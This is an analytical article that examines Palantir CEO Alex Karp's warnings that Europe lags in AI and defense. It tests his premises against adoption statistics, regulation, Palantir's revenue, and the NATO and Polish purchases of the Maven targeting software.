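# Alex Karp's warnings that Europe is falling behind in AI and defense

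## Who Alex Karp is, what Palantir sells and what he argues about Europe

Alexander Karp, born in New York in 1967, is co-founder and chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data software to armies, intelligence services, police forces and businesses. For several years he has warned that Europe, and Germany above all, is falling behind the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) and is poorly prepared for war. European governments disagree about how to respond. NATO bought Palantir's military software in March 2025, and Poland did so in November 2026. The German military has refused it, and several countries are looking for European replacements.

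Karp's warnings combine three questions that need different evidence: whether Europe lags, why it lags, and whether buying from Palantir would help. Palantir earns money when a government decides that buying would help, which is a good reason to check each of his claims separately but doesn't make any of them false.

### A Frankfurt doctorate and a Silicon Valley company

Karp knows Germany from having studied and worked there. After earning a philosophy degree at Haverford College and a law degree at Stanford, he moved to Frankfurt in the 1990s, worked as a research associate at the Sigmund Freud Institute and received a doctorate in social theory from Goethe University in 2002. He chose to write his thesis in German rather than English. It extends the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's concept of aggression by describing how jargon, aggression and culture are connected. He later sat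 on the boards of the publisher Axel Springer and the chemical company BASF, and he is co-managing director of Palantir's German subsidiary.

Karp had met the investor Peter Thiel at Stanford. The two founded Palantir with three others in 2003, and Karp became chief executive the following year, although he had no technical or business training. Thiel thought software similar to the fraud detection at PayPal, the payments company, could help find terrorists without giving up civil liberties. In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm affiliated with the CIA, invested about $2 million and introduced the founders to intelligence analysts. For two years, Palantir's engineers reworked the product to meet the analysts' requests. The company lost money for most of its history and reported its first profitable quarter under standard accounting rules in early 2023. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.48 billion and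 4,429 employees.

### The software and its buyers

Palantir's core business is data integration, which means joining records from separate databases so that people can search and analyse them as one. If a police force keeps vehicle registrations, arrest reports and phone records in three systems, an investigator who wants to know whether a suspect's car appears in an old case has to search each system and match the results by hand. Integration software links the records that concern the same person, car or address, so that one search finds them all. The customer normally supplies the data and keeps the rights to it. Palantir provides the software and often the engineers who fit it to the customer's systems.

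Palantir's best-known product is Gotham, released in 2008 for defense and intelligence work. Security agencies use it to quickly gather information about individuals from public and non-public sources, according to *Palantir* (2026), an explainer by the German international broadcaster DW. Foundry does similar work for companies and civilian agencies. Palantir also sells the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor and intelligence data for military commanders and helps them plan and choose targets.

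Palantir's American customers include the CIA, the Army and the immigration enforcement agency ICE. It also has many customers in Europe. The Netherlands and Greece used Foundry to follow the spread of COVID-19, as DW reports, and the British health service used it during the pandemic too. Airbus and the German drug maker Merck KGaA have been customers, and Ukraine's military uses Gotham. Germany's federal military has turned down Palantir's software, but state police forces pay for it. Police in Hesse and Bavaria use modified versions, and the Bavarian one, VeRA, is a cut-down Gotham meant to satisfy German data protection rules. North Rhine-Westphalia's multi-year contract was due to run out in October 2026, and the state opened new bidding to Palantir and its competitors. Poland, the newest military customer, signed for Maven in November 2026, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks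 Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

### *The Technological Republic*

In February 2025 Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, published *The Technological Republic*, a book about what the software industry owes the state. They criticize California much more than Europe. They recall that Silicon Valley grew up on military work, and that for a time after the Second World War factories in a single Californian county produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Then, they argue, a generation of founders turned to advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps, and came to see government work as an obstacle or an embarrassment.

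Karp and Zamiska then argue that drone swarms and robots run by AI will dominate future battlefields. The US Department of Defense was built to fight with conventional weapons, they say, and has to learn to design, build and buy the new kind. The engineers best able to build these weapons are, in their view, also the most reluctant to do so. *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), RevDem's review of the book, also treats this reluctance as a central problem. Karp and Zamiska conclude that the software industry has a duty to take part in national defense, and that the United States and its allies will stay dominant only if the state and the industry work together again.

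They also argue, drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that governments risk losing legitimacy and the public's consent when they fail to deliver what they have promised. They think voters will forgive a ruling class a good deal if it provides growth and security, and that democratic governments everywhere can now do that only by adopting software more efficiently. This part of the book is the closest to Karp's later complaints about Europe, because it presents slow adoption as a political danger as well as an economic one.

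Karp and Zamiska treat Europe as an ally. In the preface, they say the aim is to preserve a fragile advantage that "the United States and its allies in Europe and elsewhere" hold over their adversaries. They blame Washington and many allied governments for retreating from innovation in fields including military software, and they chart American against European defense spending since 1960. They assume that America and Europe want the same things and that a tool that strengthens one also strengthens the other.

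That assumption was soon in doubt. Ten days after Karp declared on television, while promoting the book, that the West was obviously superior, President Trump and Vice President Vance berated Ukraine's president in the Oval Office. In *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future*, Barthold (2025) wrote that a year earlier the book might have passed for a self-serving but reasonable plea for national pride. He thought the meeting had made it outdated, because it focused on the left's lost faith in the American project while the right was dismantling the alliances that the project rested on. Barthold is a hostile reviewer, but his objection matters more for a European reader than for an American one, because a government in Berlin or Warsaw that buys the software because it trusts the alliance needs the alliance to last as long as the software does.

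In a friendlier review for Quillette, *How Alex Karp Defeated European Defeatism* (2025), Anna Gát takes the book's thesis to be that American universities imported Critical Theory, the social philosophy of Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, from a traumatised postwar Europe, and with it a suspicion of technology and ambition. The authors' own outline of the book instead emphasises attacks on American and Western identity in the 1960s and 1970s. If Gát is right, Karp regards Europe as the source of the attitude he wants America to shake off, which would help explain why he treats European caution as a cultural failing where others might see a policy choice.

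### What the 22 points say about Germany and Europe

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on its X account. The post drew 32 million views within days, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of it concerns American life, including national service, the pay of public servants, religion and violent crime. On military matters, Palantir argues that free societies need hard power, which in this century will be built on software (point 4), and that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever the West decides (point 5). It also claims that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and one built on AI is beginning (point 12), and that American power has kept the great powers from fighting each other for most of a century (point 14).

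Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief* mentions Germany and Europe in only one of its 22 points, the fifteenth. That point opens with the demand that the "postwar neutering of Germany and Japan must be undone" and calls the disarming of Germany an overcorrection that is now seriously harming Europe. The rest of the point is about Japan. None of the 22 points mentions European regulation, European AI adoption or European software firms.

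Press accounts have read more into the line. Quiroz-Gutierrez says the manifesto argues that German disarmament contributed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the posted text names neither Russia nor Ukraine. He quotes from the book as well as the post, so the link may come from the book. The point is also historically imprecise. West Germany founded a new army in 1955 and had close to half a million soldiers by the later Cold War. The cuts that left today's Germany short of troops and equipment came after 1990, when most of Europe was reducing its forces, and are hard to attribute to the settlement of 1945.

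The post says that Germany should be strong again and that strength now means software. It doesn't name a supplier, but Palantir sells such software. *Palantir’s Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, a hostile commentary in Tech Policy Press, treats both the book and the post as a pitch for government money and the rest of their content as padding. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde, quoted by DW, called the post "technofascism" and urged Europe to stop new cooperation with Palantir and end its existing cooperation. The charge of salesmanship is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the book's theory is correct. Karp and Zamiska more or less concede the charge in their preface, which presents the company's deployments as the action and the book as the theory behind it.

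### The argument about Europe, step by step

Karp makes his case about Europe mostly in interviews and at conferences, a piece at a time and seldom in order. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Europe uses less AI than the United States and China, and builds less of it.
2. The causes are regulation, timid officials and hostility to technology.
3. Modern defense depends on software that has proved itself in war.
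4. Europe has no product equal to Palantir's.

Therefore a European government that refuses Palantir's software is being reckless.

Premise 1 contains two factual claims, one about adopting AI and one about building it. Adoption is the share of firms or public bodies that use AI in their work. Building AI requires companies, researchers and computing power. A country that bought all its AI from abroad could have high adoption but little ability to build. Buying from Palantir would raise adoption in Europe but do little for its ability to build AI, so the remedy addresses only half of the complaint.

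Premise 2 is a causal claim, so it is much harder to establish. Europe has strict rules and lags behind, but that doesn't show the rules caused the lag, which could also come from scarce investment capital or a market split by language and national law. Comparing countries within the European Union offers a partial test. They share much of their technology law, so large differences between them need some other explanation. If regulation is the cause, the obvious remedy is to change it, regardless of who sells the software.

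Premise 2 is also where Karp's tone has changed most. At Davos in January 2024 he spoke of Europe's lag with regret. In Warsaw in November 2026 he called European officials "half-idiots or cowards", according to *Demi idiots* (Belfiore, 2026). The headline of *US-Software*, in the regional German newspaper MOZ, limits the first insult to "many" decision-makers. Stupidity and cowardice are still explanations for Europe's lag, but they are no easier to test than hostility to technology. They also leave out the possibility that an official understood the offer and had reasons to decline it.

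Premise 3 is partly factual, since armies have used Palantir's software in war. Ukraine has used Gotham, and DW reports that Maven supplied data for numerous airstrikes in the war against Iran. But this doesn't show how much worse an army would have done with other software. The phrase "proved itself in war" also favors Palantir, because a new European product can't meet that standard until an army at war adopts it, and an army that follows Karp's advice won't adopt one.

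The case for buying from Palantir depends on premise 4, which is also a factual claim. A government could accept everything Karp says about AI, regulation and modern war and still buy from a European firm, if one offered a comparable product. Removing premise 2 would not weaken the case for buying. For now, premise 4 has support from people with no stake in Palantir. *Європа надто залежить від Palantir. Власної цифрової альтернативи вона поки не має*, ipress.ua's Ukrainian summary of reporting by Politico, describes European alternatives such as the French firms ChapsVision and Thales as fragmented and so far unable to match Palantir's scale and experience. But the premise may stop being true before a military contract ends. Most buyers also don't need a product with "no equal", since a ministry might reasonably take a somewhat worse one that it controls.

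Even if all four premises are true, Karp's conclusion also requires that going without the software be more dangerous than depending on an American company for it, an assumption he tends to leave unsaid. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) describes European governments as caught between going without proven military software and relying on foreign suppliers. The blog post *#weristhierderdumme #palantir* (ai-monitor, 2026) attacks Karp's Warsaw remarks but agrees that Europe's technological weakness is real. It still opposes buying the software, because American law can compel American providers to hand over data stored in Europe and because Washington's politics may shift. Poland's government signed with Palantir in much the same circumstances.

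## Whether Europe lags in software and AI adoption

Karp has often said since 2024 that Europe is behind, though he hasn't always meant the same thing. At Davos in January 2024, he called the European startup scene "anemic" in an interview for Axios' *Palantir CEO Alex Karp* and said that any one of Palantir's five products would be the top startup in Germany. He predicted that about 95% of the world's leading technology companies would be American within ten years. In Riyadh in May 2025, he said that people in Europe had "given up". In December 2025, he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that the world had admired German technology for a century and that nothing was left of it. He added that the German tech scene was among the worst anywhere, according to the English account in Brussels Signal's *Palantir CEO trashes 'stupid' German policies on economics and migration*.

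In 2026 Karp talked more about adoption. At Davos in January, he told Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, that America and China had each found a way to make AI work at scale. Fox Business' *Palantir CEO suggests AI 'bolsters civil liberties'* (2026) reported that he called Europe's slow adoption of technology a "structural problem" and said he had seen no political leader promise to fix it. On Palantir's earnings call in February, the chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, divided customers into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Karp extended the idea to countries, naming Canada, Northern Europe and "Europe in general" as places that were not adopting AI. By July he was also blaming regulation, saying "I've watched Europe regulate itself out of business" in Fox Business' *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*.

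Karp's claim that Europe is behind is well supported when it comes to building AI and having large software companies. But official statistics don't establish the American lead he describes in using AI, and they suggest that much of the region he singled out is ahead of the United States.

### Using AI

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. The share was 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. Adoption differs widely between countries, with 42% of businesses using AI in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

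Several national statistics offices have since published figures on AI use by businesses in 2026. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German firms with at least ten employees use AI. In Denmark the share is 59%, up from 15% three years earlier, according to official data reported in B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) gives 55% for Finland, and the Latvian statistics office's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) gives 18.5% for Latvia.

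| Share of firms using AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 59% |
| Finland | 38% | 55% |
| Sweden | 35% | – |
| Germany | 26% | 37% |
| EU average | 20% | – |
| Latvia | 12% | 18.5% |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% | – |
| Poland | 8.4% | – |
| Romania | 5.2% | – |

Denmark, Finland and Sweden had the EU's highest rates of business AI use in 2025, and the rate has since risen by 17 points in each of the two countries with newer figures. If Karp meant the Nordic countries when he named Northern Europe, and if he was talking about businesses using AI, he was wrong. Latvia's low rate slightly supports his claim if he meant to include the Baltic states. He may have meant only large software platforms like his own, since he complained on the call about hesitance to adopt "these kind of products". In that case the surveys don't refute him, but his remark is mostly about who buys from companies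 like Palantir.

Comparing Europe with America is harder, because there are good reasons not to take the survey figures at face value. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that follows the US Census Bureau's survey, reports that 24.6% of American businesses had used AI in a two-week period that ended in early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Those figures would put the United States slightly behind the EU average in late 2025 and well behind Germany now, which few people who follow the industry would believe.

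One reason is that the surveys word their questions differently. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks. European statistical offices ask once a year whether a firm uses any of several AI technologies, such as text analysis, image generation or automated workflows, so an occasional user is more likely to answer yes. The Bureau's own results changed considerably with its wording. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. When it began asking about AI in any business function, the figure rose to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment*.

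The American survey also includes businesses with fewer than ten employees, which the European figures leave out, but this probably matters less than it seems. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Bureau's data by firm size and found that 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 staff used AI, close to the figure for all businesses. Among firms with 250 or more, it was 40.7%. In Finland, 83% of firms with at least 100 employees use AI, and even in Latvia 62.9% of large firms do. Large Latvian companies are unlikely to be that far ahead of large American ones, so the two surveys' questions probably measure different things.

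Surveys disagree almost as much within one country. The ifo Institute, a Munich economic research institute, found in 2026 that 54.4% of German companies used AI, according to The Munich Eye's *More Than Half of German Businesses Now Employ Artificial Intelligence*, which is 17 points above the official German figure for the same year. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions and found that 69% of the firms were actively using AI. Little can be concluded from comparing that four-country figure with Eurostat's 20%, which would suggest a huge European lag, or from comparing the Census Bureau's 24.6% with Denmark's 59%, which would suggest an American one.

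A better argument for Karp is that user counts are a poor measure of how much firms do with AI. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its supply chain around AI each count as one user. Taylor made this distinction on the earnings call when he separated "AI adopters" from "AI native" companies. American firms may well be ahead in depth of use. But use seems light in most places so far. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. All of these surveys also leave out ministries and armies, the customers Karp often seems to have in mind.

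### Building AI and large software companies

Few dispute that Europe is far behind the United States in building AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Private investment in AI that year was $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain.

Europe's own officials have said much the same about its software industry. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report called *The future of European competitiveness*. Draghi wrote that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European and that three American firms held more than 65% of the European cloud market. No EU company worth more than €100 billion had started from scratch in the previous fifty years.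 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked for the report and presented it with him. So Karp's remark at Davos that no leader would admit to a structural problem was unfair, though he could reply that admitting a problem does not fix it.

Karp's claim that nothing is left of German technology is an exaggeration. Many of the world's large firms run their accounts, orders and inventory on software from SAP, a German company whose 2024 revenue of about €34 billion was several times Palantir's. On the February call, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, boasted that the company's AI could move customers from an older version of SAP's software to a newer one in as little as two weeks. A company in decline doesn't usually have software so widely used that other firms can make a business of upgrading it. But SAP was founded in 1972, so it also fits Draghi's point that Europe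 has failed to produce big new technology firms.

Karp's 95% forecast has until 2034 to come true. It leaves 5% of the top companies for the rest of the world, including China, which is hard to reconcile with his current view that China and America are both leaders in AI.

### Palantir's revenue as evidence

On the February call, Karp cited Palantir's results as evidence that the rest of the West was falling behind. The figures below come from Statementdog's transcript, *Palantir Technologies Inc (PLTR) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

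| Palantir revenue | Q4 2025 | Growth on a year earlier | Full year 2025 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial | $507m | 137% | $1,465m | 109% |
| US government | $570m | 66% | $1,855m | 55% |
| International commercial | $171m | 8% | $608m | 2% |
| International government | $160m | 43% | $547m | 47% |
| Total | $1,407m | 70% | $4,475m | 56% |

Palantir's sales in the United States grew 93% in the quarter and made up 77% of its total. There is no reason to doubt these figures, since a listed company that misstates its revenue breaks the law. It is less clear whether Karp can draw a conclusion about European AI from them.

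Palantir's revenue in a region is roughly the number of organisations that use AI there, multiplied by the share of them that buy from Palantir and the average amount each buyer spends. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 firms, and half of the firms in each use AI. If Palantir sells to 1% of the AI users in one country and 0.1% in the other, and buyers spend the same amount, its revenue will be ten times higher in the first country even though adoption is identical. To infer weak adoption from weak sales, Karp would have to show that the share of AI users who buy from Palantir and the amount each spends are about the same in Europe and the United States.

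Karp's own remarks suggest that Palantir's European sales are not a good measure of AI adoption there. Asked on the call whether European rearmament would speed up the international business, he said that Palantir lacked the "bandwidth" to do anything difficult outside America because American demand was so high. Two months earlier, he had told Handelsblatt that every penny he spent in Germany slowed the company's growth. A company that sends its engineers where growth is fastest will sell less elsewhere, whatever customers there want. He also said that European governments like to buy from their own suppliers, which would lower Palantir's share of the market without lowering the use of AI.

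The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, an increase of nearly half, while Palantir's international commercial revenue grew 2% in 2025. The comparison is rough because that revenue includes customers outside Europe, but it still seems to be a poor gauge of European AI adoption.

Palantir's revenue is also a poor gauge of American adoption. The company had 571 commercial customers in the United States at the end of 2025. Its 20 largest customers worldwide brought in an average of $94 million each that year, together about 42% of all revenue, so the total depends heavily on decisions by a few very large organisations. The "international" revenue figures also combine Europe with the Middle East, where Karp says adoption is going well. The strong growth in international government revenue came mainly from Britain, which is in northern Europe.

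China is the clearest counterexample to the inference that low Palantir sales mean a country lags in AI. Karp called China one of the two leaders and spoke of wide-scale adoption there, yet Palantir told investors before its 2020 stock market listing that it had chosen not to host its platforms in China. If a country can lead the world in adopting AI without buying from Palantir, low sales in Sweden or Germany are not evidence that those countries are failing. In Poland, by contrast, few firms used AI in 2025, but the government signed for Maven the following year.

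Fortune raised some of these objections in its report on the call. It added that European and Canadian governments put more weight on privacy, civil liberties and having several suppliers, so slow or selective buying may be a choice. Analysts at Bank of America took Karp's side and read the results as a warning to slow adopters. The results support a smaller claim than Karp's, that some large American organisations are getting enough value from Palantir's software to spend much more on it, and European executives in the same industries have good reason to find out why.

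Karp makes money if Europeans believe his warnings. He was speaking to investors in February, and saying that foreign customers are slow to understand his company's product flatters the company more than saying they looked at it and declined. But a seller may also know the market better than anyone and be right about it, and Draghi, who was not selling software, reached a similar view of Europe's technology industry. European software firms that warn against American suppliers also have a commercial interest.

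### Whether regulation is the cause

In July 2026 Karp blamed the lag on regulation, which he said produces companies that survive only because rules protect them from competition. On the February call he blamed the way European governments buy, and in the Handelsblatt interview he blamed a German "braking culture". He also told Handelsblatt that Germany's open-border policy was the country's dumbest decision since the war. He seems to regard migration as a separate self-inflicted harm, since his reported complaints about it concern security and social cohesion and don't explain why German firms would build less software.

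The argument that regulation holds Europe back is most plausible for building AI. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and requires testing and documentation for the riskier ones. While the law was still being negotiated, Fortune (2023) pointed out that restrictions aimed at the American giants would also bind Europe's much smaller startups. A large company can absorb compliance costs that would use up much of a startup's first funding. Draghi agreed that regulation was part of the problem, counting around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states.

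But Draghi also identifies problems that have little to do with AI rules. EU venture capital funds raised 5% of the world's total, compared with 52% for American funds. Startups expanding across Europe face different laws and languages in each country, and many founders give up on it. Close to 30% of the European startups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. European companies also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a good deal for running data centres. Europe's weakness in large technology companies is decades older than the AI Act, and repealing the Act would leave most of these problems in place.

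Regulation looks like a weaker explanation for low AI use. Danish and Romanian firms work under the same AI Act and the same European data protection law, yet Danish firms were eight times as likely to use AI in 2025. Unless national authorities enforce those laws very differently, the gap has another cause. Danish adoption also rose from 15% to 59% in the three years in which the Act came into force. It might have risen faster without the Act, and common rules could be slowing adoption in every member state to some degree, but Denmark shows that a country can have high adoption under European rules.

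Late digitisation probably explains more of the spread. In Finland, 63% of firms use enterprise resource planning software, which keeps orders, stock and accounts in one system, and 59% use software to manage customer relations. In Latvia, the shares are 39% and 20%. A firm that keeps its records on paper or in scattered spreadsheets has little data an AI system can use. Richer countries with larger firms tend to have more of both kinds of software, so the link may not be entirely causal. A lack of skills may also contribute, since Eurostat found that 40% of EU citizens lacked basic digital skills in 2025.

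*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country examined. It also found that labour productivity was higher where more firms used AI, which gives some support to Karp's view that slow adoption is harmful. In the foreword, the association's president, Vladimír Dlouhý, says that firms need skills, investment, data, infrastructure and organisational change to turn AI into higher productivity. He asks for a policy environment that lets businesses invest but, although he leads a business lobby, he does not ask for lighter AI rules.

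In the July interview, Karp said AI adoption in the United States is slow where businesses feel they aren't getting value from it or fear handing the value of their business to someone else. European businesses may hesitate for the same reasons. Karp doesn't think regulation is holding American firms back, and he rejected the idea of having no regulation at all.

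## Military readiness: what NATO and Poland bought and why Germany refused

Karp's warnings cover Europe's armies as well as its businesses. Military readiness is a force's ability to begin missions at short notice and sustain them. It depends on money, weapons, trained troops and the software that links them, and an army can have plenty of one and too little of another. Poland planned to spend 4.7% of its economic output on defense in 2025, about $51 billion, according to Defense News' *Awash with defense cash, Poland rolls out red carpet* (2025). A year later it decided it also needed new command software.

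Karp's warnings about military readiness are mostly about software. In May 2026, after a visit to Kyiv, he described his products to the German tabloid Bild as "an operating system for war". In the English version of the interview, which the blog paserbyp reproduced, he worries that people with no idea how to spend defense money will give it to firms whose products don't work, and that those firms will then be politically hard to remove. He doesn't complain that European defense budgets are too small. He also urged Europeans to buy Ukrainian weapons, which had worked in battle.

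Some German analysts share Karp's diagnosis. In *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) see considerable gaps in what the Bundeswehr, Germany's military, can do on the digital battlefield. They want it to change its procurement and its attitude to AI. But they also want digital sovereignty, meaning control over the software and data a state depends on, so they wouldn't necessarily choose Palantir.

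### How Maven works

Palantir's Maven Smart System uses machine learning to detect, classify and track objects in images, video and other intelligence from drones, satellites and sensors, according to *U.S. Expands Use of Palantir's Maven Smart System in Defense* (2025). The Polish version, code-named Saturn, will combine these sources into a shared picture of the battlefield and help officers pick out targets, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026).

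Suppose an enemy moves rocket launchers into a wood near a border. A system of this kind would handle the information roughly as follows.

1. A satellite photographs the wood, a drone films the road leading to it, and a radar records vehicles moving. The software gives each record a time and a position so that it can compare them.
2. An image-recognition model marks several shapes in the photograph as probable launchers and does the same with the drone video. It follows each vehicle from one frame to the next.
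3. The software works out which sightings are probably of the same vehicle and puts a single symbol on a map that every headquarters with access can see. An analyst can open the symbol and check the original images.
4. The software lists possible responses, such as sending another drone, firing artillery that is within range, or waiting. For each one, it can show which units are available and how long they would need.
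5. The commander approves an option, rejects them all or asks for better evidence.

The third step matters most for accuracy. Suppose the area holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers, and the image model finds 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will flag 45 launchers and about 100 harmless vehicles, so more than two thirds of its alerts will be false. If a second sensor with the same error rates has to agree, about 40 launchers and one harmless vehicle remain. The gain from joining two sources depends on the sensors making different mistakes, and a good decoy might fool both.

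Speed leaves less time for the last step. Weeks (2026) reports in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*, an article for the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, that US Central Command used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. That is one target every 86 seconds, so ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each. Weeks says the targets included an elementary school in Minab where at least 120 children died. The American government has not formally admitted responsibility for that strike, and Weeks doesn't establish whether the software, outdated information or human error put the school on a target list.

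### The claim that 20 soldiers can do the work of thousands

Maven's supporters often say that 20 to 50 soldiers using it can do work that once took hundreds or thousands. The claim seems to come from a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The corps had tested Maven in a long series of exercises. By her account, about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell could match the efficiency of the US cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000.

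The comparison is between two targeting staffs about twenty years apart, one in exercises and one in a war. A brigade still can't shrink to a platoon, because somebody has to fire the guns, drive the trucks and hold the ground. Communications and sensors also improved greatly over that time, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. A fairer test would put two similar staffs through the same exercise, one using Maven and the other a rival product, and compare their errors as well as their speed.

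Probasco also credits the corps' practice of having engineers and soldiers work side by side and change the software after each exercise. A European army that bought the same software but kept the engineers out might get less from it.

### NATO's purchase and its spread

The NCIA, NATO's procurement agency for communications and software, finalised the purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025 and announced it on 14 April. NATO's version, MSS NATO, is for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations from the SHAPE headquarters in Belgium. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) gives no price, but says the purchase took only six months from setting out the requirement, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. It also says the command expected to start using the system within 30 days.

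A SHAPE representative told the defense publication Janes that the allies had agreed to buy Maven from Palantir without a competition (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). The representative said that Maven was already "active and proven" across nine NATO nations. It can also share data from older command systems that previously couldn't exchange it, which makes it very attractive to an alliance whose members have bought different equipment for decades.

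Karp can fairly cite this purchase as evidence that a demanding customer wanted his software and that Palantir could deliver it quickly. But NATO saved time partly by not inviting other bids, so the purchase is weak evidence of whether another supplier could have met the requirement. An official at the alliance's transformation command told Janes that NATO would demonstrate Maven at an interoperability exercise that spring but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it alongside other systems there.

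NATO first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025. That August, its Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, hosted a course for more than 100 participants, with separate versions for users and developers. The head of SHAPE's Maven task force said the next exercise, Steadfast Duel, would be the command's "first real test" of the technology, according to the centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). The centre described the exercise as a crucial step towards full operational capability, which NATO had therefore not reached five months after the purchase.

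The centre also wrote that Maven was deployed across Allied Command Operations, but seven months later the rollout was still under way. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of the joint force command in Norfolk, Virginia, said that SHAPE and the joint force command in Brunssum in the Netherlands had installed Maven, and that Norfolk would begin integrating it in April or May. Morley was positive about the system, but he told Rozouvan, in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and needed to be careful about how data went in and came out.

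This caution makes the purchase weaker evidence for Karp's warnings, though it is sensible a year into a large project and doesn't suggest that Maven is failing. The NATO officers quoted in these accounts expect better and faster decisions, but none reports how much faster a headquarters became or whether it made fewer mistakes.

### Poland's contract

Poland moved more slowly than NATO. Its cyber command signed a cooperation memorandum with Palantir in 2024, and its defense minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, signed a letter of intent with Karp in October 2025. At the signing, the minister called Palantir the "absolute leader in data management", according to PAP's *Poland's defence ministry signs letter of intent with American Palantir Technologies INC*. The contract for Maven followed on 27 November 2026.

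Kosiniak-Kamysz estimated its value at about $300 million over five years, according to a Bloomberg report that the Ukrainian site InternetUA carried in translation. That is about $60 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of Poland's 2025 defense budget. The five years begin only when the cyber command puts the system into service. The minister said all branches and commands would benefit, from the General Staff to the territorial defense forces. Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to use Maven for logistics, cyberdefense, training, reconnaissance and command.

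Poland has a reason to hurry. Three Russian missiles fell on its territory in the second half of November, without causing casualties, according to the same Bloomberg report. A government in that position may reasonably prefer a product its allies already use to a better one that might arrive in several years.

The ministry also tried to preempt the main objection to an American supplier by saying that the software would run on the military's own closed infrastructure and that Palantir would have no access to the data or encryption keys and no remote access to the system. Palantir will also be unable to shut the system down remotely, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland's deal with Palantir* (2026). Polish intelligence services checked the software before the purchase, and the General Staff and the cyber command analysed whether it met the military's needs.

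This didn't satisfy the critics. In early November, activists and some politicians had marched to the presidential palace to demand an independent, public audit of the risks and a parliamentary debate before any signature. After the signing, Piotr Mieczkowski, an industry representative, objected to relying on technology from outside Europe. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, warned that the deal would deepen dependence on the United States and weaken the prospects of European alternatives. Świerczyński (2026) wrote in *Czar czy czort?* that no military order in a long time had aroused such distrust and protest.

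Mieczkowski's industry may gain from a European preference, but the demand for an audit is harder to dismiss. Intelligence services are probably better placed than outside experts to inspect classified software, but the public can't check their findings. The ministry's assurances about access also leave open who will fix faults and install new versions over five years. Polish staff could do it with files from Palantir, though they would need more skill than if the company's engineers were let in.

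Poland's decision was connected to NATO's, so it is not a second independent endorsement, though Karp may want to count it as one. In choosing the software, the Polish military assessed how well it would work with NATO's operational and strategic commands, for which NATO had already bought Maven. Any rival therefore had to be compatible with Palantir's system as well as good at the job. Poland's choice is good evidence that Maven suits a NATO member that wants to connect quickly, but weaker evidence that it is better than all the alternatives.

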